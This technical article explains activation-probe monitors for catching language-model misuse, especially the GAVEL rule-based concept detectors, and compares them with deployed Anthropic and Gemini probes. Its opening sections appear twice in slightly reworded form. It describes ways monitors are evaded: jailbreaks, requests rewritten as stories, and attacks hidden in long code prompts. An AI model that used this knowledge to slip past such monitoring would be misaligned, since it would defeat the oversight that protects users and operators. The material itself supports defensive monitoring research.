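# Safety rules built from separately detected concepts inside a language model

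## Why monitors read a model's internal activity, and why split the target into parts

Activation monitoring aims to catch misuse of a language model by reading the numbers the model computes internally, as well as its input and output text. Most activation monitors look for a whole class of misuse, such as phishing or hate speech. Rule-based activation monitoring instead uses detectors for smaller concepts, such as "making a threat" or "taxation", and a written rule that states which combinations of them count as a violation. The fullest working version is in *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which also provides much of the direct evidence for the approach.

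### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. It passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises the list based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one token. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that an activation typically holds between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. A 500-token reply from a model with 32 layers therefore produces 16,000 activations.

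One reason to read activations is that it takes much less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. A second model about as capable as the first can double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The first model has already computed its activations, so a monitor that reads them adds only a small calculation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a simple detector reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

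The other reason is that users can disguise a forbidden request by paraphrasing it, putting it in code words or translating it, and a filter that relies on surface wording may miss it. The model has to work out what the request means in order to answer it, so the meaning should show up in the activations whatever the wording. The evidence for this is mixed. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on requests for help with cyberattacks. When they applied publicly known jailbreaks (tricks of wording that get a model to comply with what it would otherwise refuse), the detector they chose missed 2.4% of the requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 8.7%. When another model had rewritten the requests as stories, the detector missed 42% and Flash only 21%.

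### From labelled examples to a detector

Building a detector starts with labelled texts: 1 for those that show the target, 0 for the rest. The developer runs each text through the model and saves the activations. Kramár and colleagues took them from one layer in the middle of the model, while Cunningham and colleagues joined all the layers end to end. The developer then fits a small classifier to the saved numbers, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The simplest kind computes

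p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 on the texts with the target and near 0 on the others. The laboratories call such a classifier a probe.

A detector that scores each token must combine those scores into one for the whole conversation. Averaging them all is easy but can fail badly. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code, and a detector that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them because the few tokens that revealed an attack barely changed the average. Their chosen detector, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%.

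There is a still simpler method, which needs no training loop at all. Call the activations from texts that show a concept A⁺ and those from texts that do not A⁻. The concept vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(A⁺) − mean(A⁻)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two threatening texts give (4, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4). Two harmless texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, 2). To score a new activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add the results. An activation of (5, 3) scores 3×5 + 2×3 = 21, and (2, 1) scores 8. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 3), scores 16.5, so a cutoff at that score would classify the first activation as a threat and the second as harmless.

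Rozenfeld and colleagues object that a single direction loses the variety in how a concept appears and may discard useful information, so they use a trained classifier instead. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino et al., 2026) reports that one direction at one layer was enough to separate safe from unsafe concepts in tests across several domains and 16 languages besides English. The two positions are compatible because safe versus unsafe is a coarse distinction, and telling a threat from a stern reminder may well take more than one direction.

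### Thresholds and errors

A detector outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the monitor acts. That cutoff is the threshold. Take an invented test with 100 real violations and 1,000 permitted conversations, and try two thresholds on the same detector:

| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 100) | Permitted conversations flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
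|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 10 | 75% | 1% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of permitted conversations that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

On a service with a million permitted conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, and there may be far fewer real violations than that. Developers therefore try hard to keep the false positive rate low. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted errors on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

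AUC measures a detector's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two violations score 0.9 and 0.6 and two permitted conversations score 0.7 and 0.2, the violation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUC can still produce too many false positives, because the operator may have set the threshold too low.

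### What the laboratories had deployed by 2026

Detectors of this kind were running in commercial products by early 2026. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its detector was trained on whole exchanges between user and model, each with a single label for harmfulness. It scores the exchange token by token as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a language model that uses more compute examines the exchange as a second classifier, and the final verdict combines the two scores.

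Anthropic ran this system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which verdicts do not affect users. The detector escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one escalation in a hundred. The designers intended something like this, because an unneeded escalation uses only a little more computing, which is better than refusing a user unnecessarily. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false positive rate.

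At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained their detectors on one yes-or-no label, cyber misuse, and applied them to the user's prompt only. Their findings informed the detectors that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They too got the best results by adding a language model as a second stage. Deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the detector or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

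Anthropic has since extended the method to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time, and SC Media described them as specific to cyber threats. In July the security vendor NeuralTrust described the same two-stage arrangement for Claude Opus 5, with a probe on all traffic followed by a language-model classifier.

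Both laboratory papers use category detectors, each trained to detect a whole class of misuse without splitting it into parts. Neither paper combines separately detected concepts through a written rule. When one detector was not precise enough, these systems added a second classifier.

### Three complaints about category detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that training a detector on a whole category, such as hate speech, makes it imprecise. A classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from the rest, and hate speech datasets contain many references to ethnic groups. A detector trained on them may learn to treat any mention of an ethnic group as evidence of hate speech, and so flag a harmless talk about ethnic culture.

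Besides giving that example, they measured the problem more generally. They trained a category detector on activations for nine kinds of misuse and tested it on harmless conversations written to resemble each kind. It flagged 7% of these conversations on average, and 35% of those resembling phishing. In the Gemini results, the chosen detector similarly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity, even though its training data included harmless security prompts. The cybersecurity test prompts included questions such as how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

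It is less clear how much of this is due to category detectors in particular. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text and a prompt describing what to look for, flagged 14% of the same harmless security prompts, about twice as many as the detector. Kramár and colleagues had also set their thresholds to tolerate some false positives. Attack and defence look alike in cybersecurity, so any monitor that has to return one verdict on "cyber misuse" will have trouble with borderline cases.

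The next complaint is that category detectors are hard to fit to an operator's own policy. An operator may want to enforce a rule that no public dataset matches, such as a company's internal policy or a ban on infringing one particular firm's intellectual property. With a category detector, the operator must collect new examples, which Rozenfeld and colleagues put at thousands of activations per category, and retrain whenever the policy changes. Real policies change and can make distinctions too fine for a detector with a single label such as "vulnerability discovery". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model's safeguards now let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, where it more often serves attackers.

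Ordinary detectors can perhaps be trained to handle custom policies. *AASE* (2026), a Google framework, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three enterprise policies, using paired examples that teach a detector to ignore topic and style. The remaining objection is that someone has to assemble suitable examples for each new policy.

The last complaint is that a category detector outputs a label such as "hate speech" and a score with no explanation, so an auditor cannot tell which part of the text was responsible. Rozenfeld and colleagues put this a little differently, stressing the lack of token-level signals.

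## Why monitors read a model's internal activity, and why split the target into parts

Activation monitoring is a way to catch misuse of a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally, as well as its input and output text. Most activation monitors look for a whole class of misuse, such as phishing or hate speech. Rule-based activation monitoring instead detects smaller concepts, such as "making a threat" or "taxation", and uses written rules to define which combinations count as a violation. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues' *GAVEL*, a paper from Ben Gurion University and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, presents the fullest working version. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Much of the direct evidence for the approach comes from this one paper.

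### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the list using the tokens that came before. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's output. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that an activation typically holds between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. A 500-token reply from a model with 32 layers therefore produces 16,000 activations.

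One reason to read a model's activations is that it costs less than having a second language model read every conversation. A second model about as capable as the first can double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The first model already computes its activations as it runs, so a monitor that reads them adds only a small calculation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simple detector reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion to process the same token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

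The other reason to read activations is that users can disguise a forbidden request by paraphrasing it, putting it in code words or translating it, and a filter that relies on wording may miss it. The model has to work out what the request means to answer it, so the meaning should show up in the activations whatever the wording. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on requests for help with cyberattacks. When they applied publicly known jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), their chosen detector missed 2.4% of the requests, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. When another model had rewritten the requests as stories, the detector missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

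### From labelled examples to a detector

Building a detector starts with labelled texts: 1 for those that show the target, 0 for the rest. The developer runs each text through the model and saves the activations. Kramár and colleagues took them from one layer in the middle of the model, while Cunningham and colleagues joined all the layers end to end. The developer then fits a small classifier to the saved numbers, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The simplest kind computes

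p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 on the texts with the target and near 0 on the others. The laboratories call such a classifier a probe.

A detector scores each token in a conversation, so a monitor needs a way to combine many scores into one. Averaging them all is simple but can fail badly. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code, and a detector that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them because the few relevant tokens had little effect on the average. The detector they chose, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%.

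A still simpler method needs no training loop at all. Call the activations from texts that show a concept A⁺ and those from texts that do not A⁻. The concept vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(A⁺) − mean(A⁻)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two threatening texts give (4, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4). Two harmless texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, 2). The score of a new activation is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. An activation of (5, 3) scores 3×5 + 2×3 = 21, and (2, 1) scores 8. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 3), scores 16.5, so a cutoff there would classify the first activation as a threat and the second as harmless.

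Rozenfeld and colleagues object that a single direction doesn't capture the variety in how a concept appears and may discard useful information, and they use a trained classifier instead. But Ermellino and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that safe and unsafe concepts separate along one direction at one layer, in tests across several domains and 16 languages besides English. Both may be right, since safe versus unsafe is a coarse distinction, and telling a threat from a stern reminder may well take more than one direction.

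### Thresholds and errors

A detector outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the monitor acts. That cutoff is the threshold. Take an invented test with 100 real violations and 1,000 permitted conversations, and try two thresholds on the same detector:

| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 100) | Permitted conversations flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
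|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 10 | 75% | 1% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of permitted conversations that it flags. With a higher threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but usually misses more real violations.

On a service with a million permitted conversations a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 daily false alarms, which may far outnumber the real violations. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks.

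AUC measures a detector's performance independently of any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two violations score 0.9 and 0.6 and two permitted conversations score 0.7 and 0.2, the violation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUC can still have an intolerable FPR in use if the operator sets the threshold too low.

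### What the laboratories had deployed by 2026

Detectors of this kind were running in commercial products by early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its detector was trained on whole exchanges between user and model, each with a single label for harmfulness. It scores an exchange token by token as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a language model that uses more compute examines the exchange as a second classifier, and the final verdict combines the two scores.

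Anthropic ran this system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which verdicts do not affect users. The detector escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalation in a hundred ended in a flag. The design tolerates unneeded escalations because each one uses only a little computing, whereas an unneeded refusal leaves a user without an answer. The 0.05% is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones.

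Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their detectors on one yes-or-no label, cyber misuse, and applied them only to the user's prompt. Their findings informed the detectors that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Adding a language model as a second stage helped here too. Deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of cases gave a lower error than using the detector or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

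Anthropic has also applied the method to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time, and SC Media described the probes as specific to cyber threats. In July the security vendor NeuralTrust described a similar two-stage setup for Claude Opus 5, with a probe on all traffic followed by a language-model classifier.

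Both laboratory papers use category detectors, each trained to detect a whole class of misuse without splitting it into parts. Neither paper combines separately detected concepts through a written rule. When one detector was not precise enough, the laboratories added a second classifier after it.

### Three complaints about category detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that training a detector on a whole category makes it imprecise. A classifier learns whatever separates its positive examples from the rest, and collections of hate speech contain many references to ethnic groups. A detector trained on them may therefore treat any mention of an ethnic group as evidence of hate speech and flag a harmless talk about ethnic culture.

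They also measured the problem more generally. They trained a category detector on activations for nine kinds of misuse and tested it on harmless conversations written to resemble each kind. Its false positive rate was 7% on average and 35% for phishing. Similarly, in the Gemini results, the chosen detector flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity, including questions such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The detector made these errors even though its training data contained harmless security prompts. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

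It is less clear how far these false alarms are due to the use of category detectors in particular. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, flagged 14% of the same harmless security prompts, about twice as many as the detector. Kramár and colleagues had also deliberately set their thresholds to tolerate some false alarms. Attack and defence look alike in cybersecurity, so any monitor that has to return one verdict on "cyber misuse" will have trouble with borderline cases.

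Another difficulty is that an operator may want to enforce a policy that no public dataset matches, such as a company's internal rules or a ban on infringing one firm's intellectual property. With a category detector, the operator must collect new examples, which Rozenfeld and colleagues estimate at thousands of activations per category, and retrain the detector each time the policy changes. Real policies make fine distinctions and change over time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model's safeguards now let users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, where it more often serves attackers. A detector with the single label "vulnerability discovery" cannot distinguish between the two.

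An ordinary detector trained for a custom policy could perhaps identify violations of it. *AASE* (2026), a monitoring framework listed among Google's research publications, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three enterprise policies, using paired examples meant to separate the safety signal from topic and style. The main objection is therefore the labour of assembling suitable examples for each new policy.

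Finally, a category detector outputs a label such as "hate speech" and a score, but no reasons. The detector guarding Claude produces a score at every token, so an auditor could at least look up where the score rose. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for some detectors when they complain that nobody can tell which part of the text was responsible. But the auditor still couldn't tell why the detector raised the alarm, for instance whether it was because of the insult or merely the name of the group.

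### Splitting the target

The proposal replaces a single detector that gives the verdict with separate detectors for concept elements and a rule that combines their results. A concept element is a small named unit of topic, task, directive or behaviour. A typical rule forbids one element outright and forbids a second only when it appears with a third. For example, a rule could block "spreading hate speech" in all cases and "making a threat" only alongside "taxation", a combination that occurs when a fraudster poses as a tax official. A question about a tax return passes because it contains only "taxation". A threat in a crime story also passes because it contains only "making a threat"; an operator who wants to forbid all threats has to write that into the rule. When the rule fires, the system records which elements satisfied it, and the operator can change the combination without changing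 the detectors.

Rozenfeld and colleagues took the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders have long shared written detection rules. GAVEL stands for Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic. Splitting the target has two drawbacks. Each element's detector must work in combinations that were absent from its training, finding "taxation" in a threat as reliably as in a question about deductions, and someone has to think of a harmful combination before a rule can catch it. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on four open models of between four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial systems above. GAVEL appeared at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described it as a research project.

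## Defining a concept element and training its detector

Before a rule can forbid threats about taxes, someone has to decide what counts as a threat, write examples of threats, and train a detector on the model's activations for those examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues did this for 23 concept elements, which they call "cognitive elements". One of them, "threaten", is a useful example because it appears in three of GAVEL's nine rules, those against tax scams, racist content and anti-LGBTQ content.

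### Choosing the elements

GAVEL assigns elements to individual tokens, and a token can carry several or none. In their conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues call an element a "mid-level behavioral unit", which puts it somewhere between a single word and a whole category of misuse. Their list has four kinds:

| Kind | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directive to the user | buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
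| Task | create content; build trust; craft queries in SQL, a database language |
| Behaviour | engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as a human; be sycophantic; be conspiratorial |
| Topic | taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

The kinds make the list easier to read but don't affect the detector, which has one output for each of the 23 elements.

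Each element has a short written definition. "Threaten" covers intimidation through threats, for example of harm, legal or tax consequences, or urgent escalation. "Taxation" covers any mention of taxes, tax authorities or tax-related demands. The definitions overlap because a threat of a tax penalty fits both, and this makes training harder.

The hardest choice is how narrow to make each element. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that very narrow elements make rules unwieldy. If every variant of hate speech had its own element, a rule against hate speech would have to list them all. Very broad elements bring back the false positives of category detectors. A detector trained on a general dataset of "untruthfulness", for instance, may flag storytelling. For threats, "threatening a tax audit by phone" would be too narrow to reuse in the rule against racist content, while "being hostile" would be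 so broad that it included rude replies and angry complaints.

The recommended approach is to work from the top down. The designer starts with a concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than a broad category such as "all phone scams". The designer then picks a few activities and topics that make up the misuse, perhaps "masquerade as a human", "threaten" and "payment tools", and finally writes the rule that combines them.

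This advice comes from the authors' experience, not from an experiment that varied the size of the elements, and their own elements vary in breadth. "Incorrect SQL syntax" is narrow and is used in only one rule. "Create content" covers posts, articles and reports, which make up a large part of what people use language models for. "Spread hate speech" covers abusive, hostile or demeaning language against individuals or groups, so it is about as broad as the category that the authors criticise elsewhere. The two rules that use it also require the model to be creating content and discussing a particular group, so most of their precision has to come from combining the elements.

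### Writing examples and collecting activations

The next step is to write an excitation dataset, a collection of short texts that exemplify one element. The dataset for "threaten" contains sentences such as "You will regret this unless you pay me." People can write these texts by hand, but Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate 300 for each element, using 240 for training and 60 for validation. Their 23 datasets contain 6,900 texts in total, whereas they trained their category detector on 9,000 whole conversations, 1,000 for each kind of misuse.

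This approach requires less writing but may not much reduce the number of activations used for training. Each text yields one activation per token, so if the model produces 20 tokens for each of the 240 texts, the detector trains on 4,800 activations for "threaten" alone.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tried feeding each text to the model and saving its activations at every token, but these often matched the intended element only weakly. They don't analyse the reason in detail. A plausible one is that most tokens in a threatening sentence aren't threatening by themselves. Their example "If you don't come now I will get angry" starts with the same words as "If you don't come now you'll miss the cake", and the model computes the activations for those words before it has processed the rest of the sentence. Labelling every token "threaten" therefore gives the detector many examples with hardly any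 threat in them.

The developer puts each text inside the instruction "Think about *c* while revising the following: *s*", where *c* is the name of the element and *s* is the text. For example, the model is told to think about making threats while revising "You will regret this unless you pay me." It might then write "Pay me now or you'll be sorry." The developer discards the activations for the instruction and the original sentence, saves those for the tokens of the revision, and labels all of them "threaten".

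The technique adapts earlier work by Zou and colleagues on eliciting concepts through instructions. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their version with two simpler ones, in which the model either just read the text or was told to revise it by an instruction that didn't name the element. Naming the element gave the highest classification accuracy.

In a model of this type, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the model computes the same activations for a sentence it has just written as for the same sentence pasted in at the same place. The act of writing a threat, rather than reading one, therefore cannot explain why the activations are better. The benefit must come from the preceding text, which names the concept, or from the wording that the model chooses for its revision.

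Many models have had safety training and may refuse to revise a threat or a piece of hate speech while thinking about it. If the developer leaves these refusals in the data, the detector will be trained on responses like "I can't help with that" labeled "threaten". Checking the generated revisions should catch the refusals.

### Does thinking about a threat resemble making one?

The words "making threats" come shortly before every revision in the "threaten" training dataset, but they may not appear in a real tax scam. GAVEL reads the model's attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and during training some of that information will come from the instruction. A detector trained on it could learn to respond to threats as a topic, and respond less well to the act of threatening.

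Such a detector might raise false alarms when a model summarises a thriller or explains how to report blackmail. It might also miss a threat in bland official language, such as "Failure to respond by Friday will result in further action", where the concept of a threat is less prominent.

There is good indirect evidence that the training carries over to ordinary conversations to some degree. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on conversations written by GPT-4.1. These included no instruction to think about an element before each reply, and the rules still caught most of the violations. That would be hard to explain if the detectors had learned only to recognise the instruction.

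But catching violations doesn't show whether the "threaten" detector can distinguish making a threat from mentioning one. In the tax scam tests, a detector that responded to any mention of threats would probably do just as well, because people asking ordinary tax questions seldom mention them. Conversations about tax scams would be harder cases. For example, if a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks whether it's genuine, the model discusses both taxes and threats without threatening anyone.

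Rozenfeld and colleagues claim that GAVEL responds to intention. Their example is a harmless conversation about SQL that all the baseline methods flagged but GAVEL did not. They suggest that a remark about a query returning "arbitrary results" triggered the baselines, whereas GAVEL detects only cases in which the model intentionally writes improper SQL. This is weak evidence, because the written definition of "incorrect SQL syntax" requires only malformed SQL, not intention, and the queries in that conversation were well formed. GAVEL could have left the conversation unflagged simply because it contained no malformed SQL.

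The accuracy gain from the prompt is also hard to interpret. If the researchers collected the test activations with the same prompt, the element's name came before the test revisions too, which made the task easier for a reason unrelated to threats in real conversations.

A direct test would use three sets of matched texts. In the first the model threatens someone, in the second it quotes or explains the same threats, and in the third it writes about something unrelated, such as gardening, while following an instruction to think about threats. If the detector scored the first set high and the other two low, it would be tracking the act of threatening. High scores on the third set would mean that the instruction alone could trigger it. GAVEL's published experiments don't include this comparison, so it remains an open question whether its detectors track what a model is doing rather than what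 it is discussing.

### Which activations the detector reads

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part then transforms the numbers for each token separately. Most activation monitors read the combined result at the end of a layer. GAVEL reads only the output of the attention part, and it does so at several layers and joins the lists end to end:

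r = [a₁₃, a₁₄, …, a₂₆]

where a₁₃ is the attention output at layer 13 for the current token, and so on. Mistral-7B, the model used for most of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each attention output. Fourteen layers give 57,344 numbers per token.

To justify the choice of attention, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a second detector on values from inside the feedforward part of the same layers. They then compared how well the rules worked with each:

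| Category | TPR, feedforward | TPR, attention | FPR, feedforward | FPR, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 99% | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ | 95% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Phishing | 85% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Racism | 31% | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| Delusion | 88% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 90% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 79% | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| SQL injection | 98% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
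| Tax scam | 76% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| General harmless data | – | – | 20.4% | 1% |

The average true positive rate was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with feedforward values. More than half of that gap comes from the racism concept. Without it, attention outputs still lead, 95% to about 89%. Attention outputs also had a far lower false positive rate on general harmless data, though they did slightly worse on SQL injection and raised more false alarms on racism.

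Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that attention localises the elements better. That may be right, but the comparison changed the size of the input as well as its source. The feedforward lists were four times as long, and a detector with four times as many inputs has more opportunity to fit accidental patterns when it is trained on the same few hundred texts per element. The experiment also compared attention with only one alternative, which may not be the strongest. It left out the combined output of the layer, which most other monitors use.

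To choose the layers, they compared four blocks of consecutive layers in Mistral-7B and found that layers 13 to 26 gave the best balance between detections and false alarms. (They give the range as 13 to 27 when describing the attention experiment.) This agrees with earlier research that found abstract meaning in the middle and later layers. Early layers tend to hold information about individual words, and the last ones are closely tied to predicting the next token.

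The number of layers a detector needs probably depends on the task. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, one layer was enough to separate safe content from unsafe. GAVEL has to distinguish 23 elements, some of them as similar as "provide or give" and "send or transfer", and different elements may be easiest to detect at different depths. The comparison of layer blocks does not show whether one or two layers would have been enough.

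Both experiments measured success on the same nine kinds of misuse that GAVEL's main evaluation uses. The chosen source and layers may therefore suit those nine better than they would suit a new policy, and a model with a different number of layers would need its own comparison.

### The detector

The detector is a small recurrent neural network, a kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. It has three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), with 256 units in each layer. A GRU updates its memory by mixing the old value with a new candidate value:

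h_new = (1 − z) × h_old + z × h_candidate

The network computes the gate z, a value between 0 and 1, from the current input and the old memory. The unit keeps its old memory when z is near 0 and replaces it when z is near 1.

The network processes tokens in segments of five, which is shorter than many threats. "You will regret this unless you pay me" has eight words, so at least one segment boundary falls inside it. Splitting a threat this way loses less context than the segment length suggests, because each activation already contains information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens. By the time the model reaches "pay me", the activation can reflect that the demand follows "you will regret this".

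The network's final output is one probability for each element. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so "threaten" and "taxation" can in principle both be at 0.95 on the same token. This is necessary for rules about combinations, because if the probabilities had to add up to 1, two elements could never both have a high probability.

The network is large relative to its training data, though small relative to a language model. If the first GRU layer takes the joined list directly, it needs 57,344 × 256 × 3 weights, or about 44 million, because a GRU has three sets of input weights. The training set has 5,520 texts, and although each contains many tokens, tokens from the same sentence are far from independent examples. Overfitting is therefore a concern, and the best check for it is to test the network on conversations unlike the training texts.

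Training uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. For each activation it adds up a penalty for every element:

L = − Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here p is the detector's probability for an element, and y is its label, 1 or 0. Only the first term counts when y is 1 and only the second when y is 0, so the loss shrinks as p approaches y. Rozenfeld and colleagues minimise this loss with Adam, a common training algorithm, on batches that mix texts from all 23 datasets.

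### One label for each example

Every training text has the label 1 for the element whose dataset it belongs to and 0 for the other 22. These labels can be wrong when a text fits more than one element. For example, "You will regret this unless you pay me" belongs to the "threaten" dataset, so training treats it as a negative example of "send or transfer", even though it demands money. A version that demanded gift cards would also be treated as a negative example of "payment tools", despite fitting that element too.

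Suppose the detector gives this sentence 0.9 for "threaten", 0.6 for "send or transfer" and almost 0 for everything else. The loss, using natural logarithms, is −log 0.9 − log 0.4, or about 1.02. If the detector lowers its score for "send or transfer" to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.21. Training therefore pushes the detector to give a low score to an element that the sentence contains.

The effect depends on how often the datasets overlap. If 60 of the "threaten" texts demand a payment and 20 of the "send or transfer" texts contain a threat, then 80 texts have both features, but 60 of them are labelled only "threaten" and 20 only "send or transfer". If the detector can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises the loss by outputting 0.75 for "threaten" and 0.25 for "send or transfer", even though all 80 texts contain both.

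This is true of single-label training in general. The loss is lowest when each output equals the share of similar training examples with that label, and those shares add up to 1 because every example has exactly one label. The architecture allows several elements to have high probabilities at once, but a perfect fit to the training data would never put two above 0.5 on the same token.

In practice the detector can still find combinations. When it generalises to texts unlike any in its training set, it may well respond to a threat and a tax demand separately. Low thresholds also help, because an output of 0.25 counts as a detection if the threshold is 0.2. Rozenfeld and colleagues report tokens with several elements above their thresholds in 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected, so the outputs are not mutually exclusive. A rule also doesn't need both elements on one token,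 because GAVEL normally collects detections over the whole conversation. A scammer can satisfy the rule by mentioning taxes in one sentence and making a threat in the next.

Suppression would probably do the most damage to the tax scam rule. The rule requires both "threaten" and "taxation", and the definition of "threaten" includes tax consequences, so some threats about tax may well have served as negative examples of "taxation". In GAVEL's comparison with GPT-4 as a monitor, tax scams had the lowest detection rate of the nine categories, at 86%. This is consistent with suppression but doesn't establish it as the cause. The romance scam rule requires at least three elements, yet it caught every violation in the same comparison.

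The training set also lacks examples labeled 0 for all 23 elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the developer doesn't have to collect harmless text. But the detector then learns to distinguish threats from hate speech, SQL and tax talk, and never from a recipe or a football report. Until someone sets the thresholds, its output on such texts is partly a matter of chance. The missing examples may be one reason GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations in UltraChat, a public collection of chats. They can't be the whole explanation, since the category detector also trained without harmless conversations and flagged only 3%.

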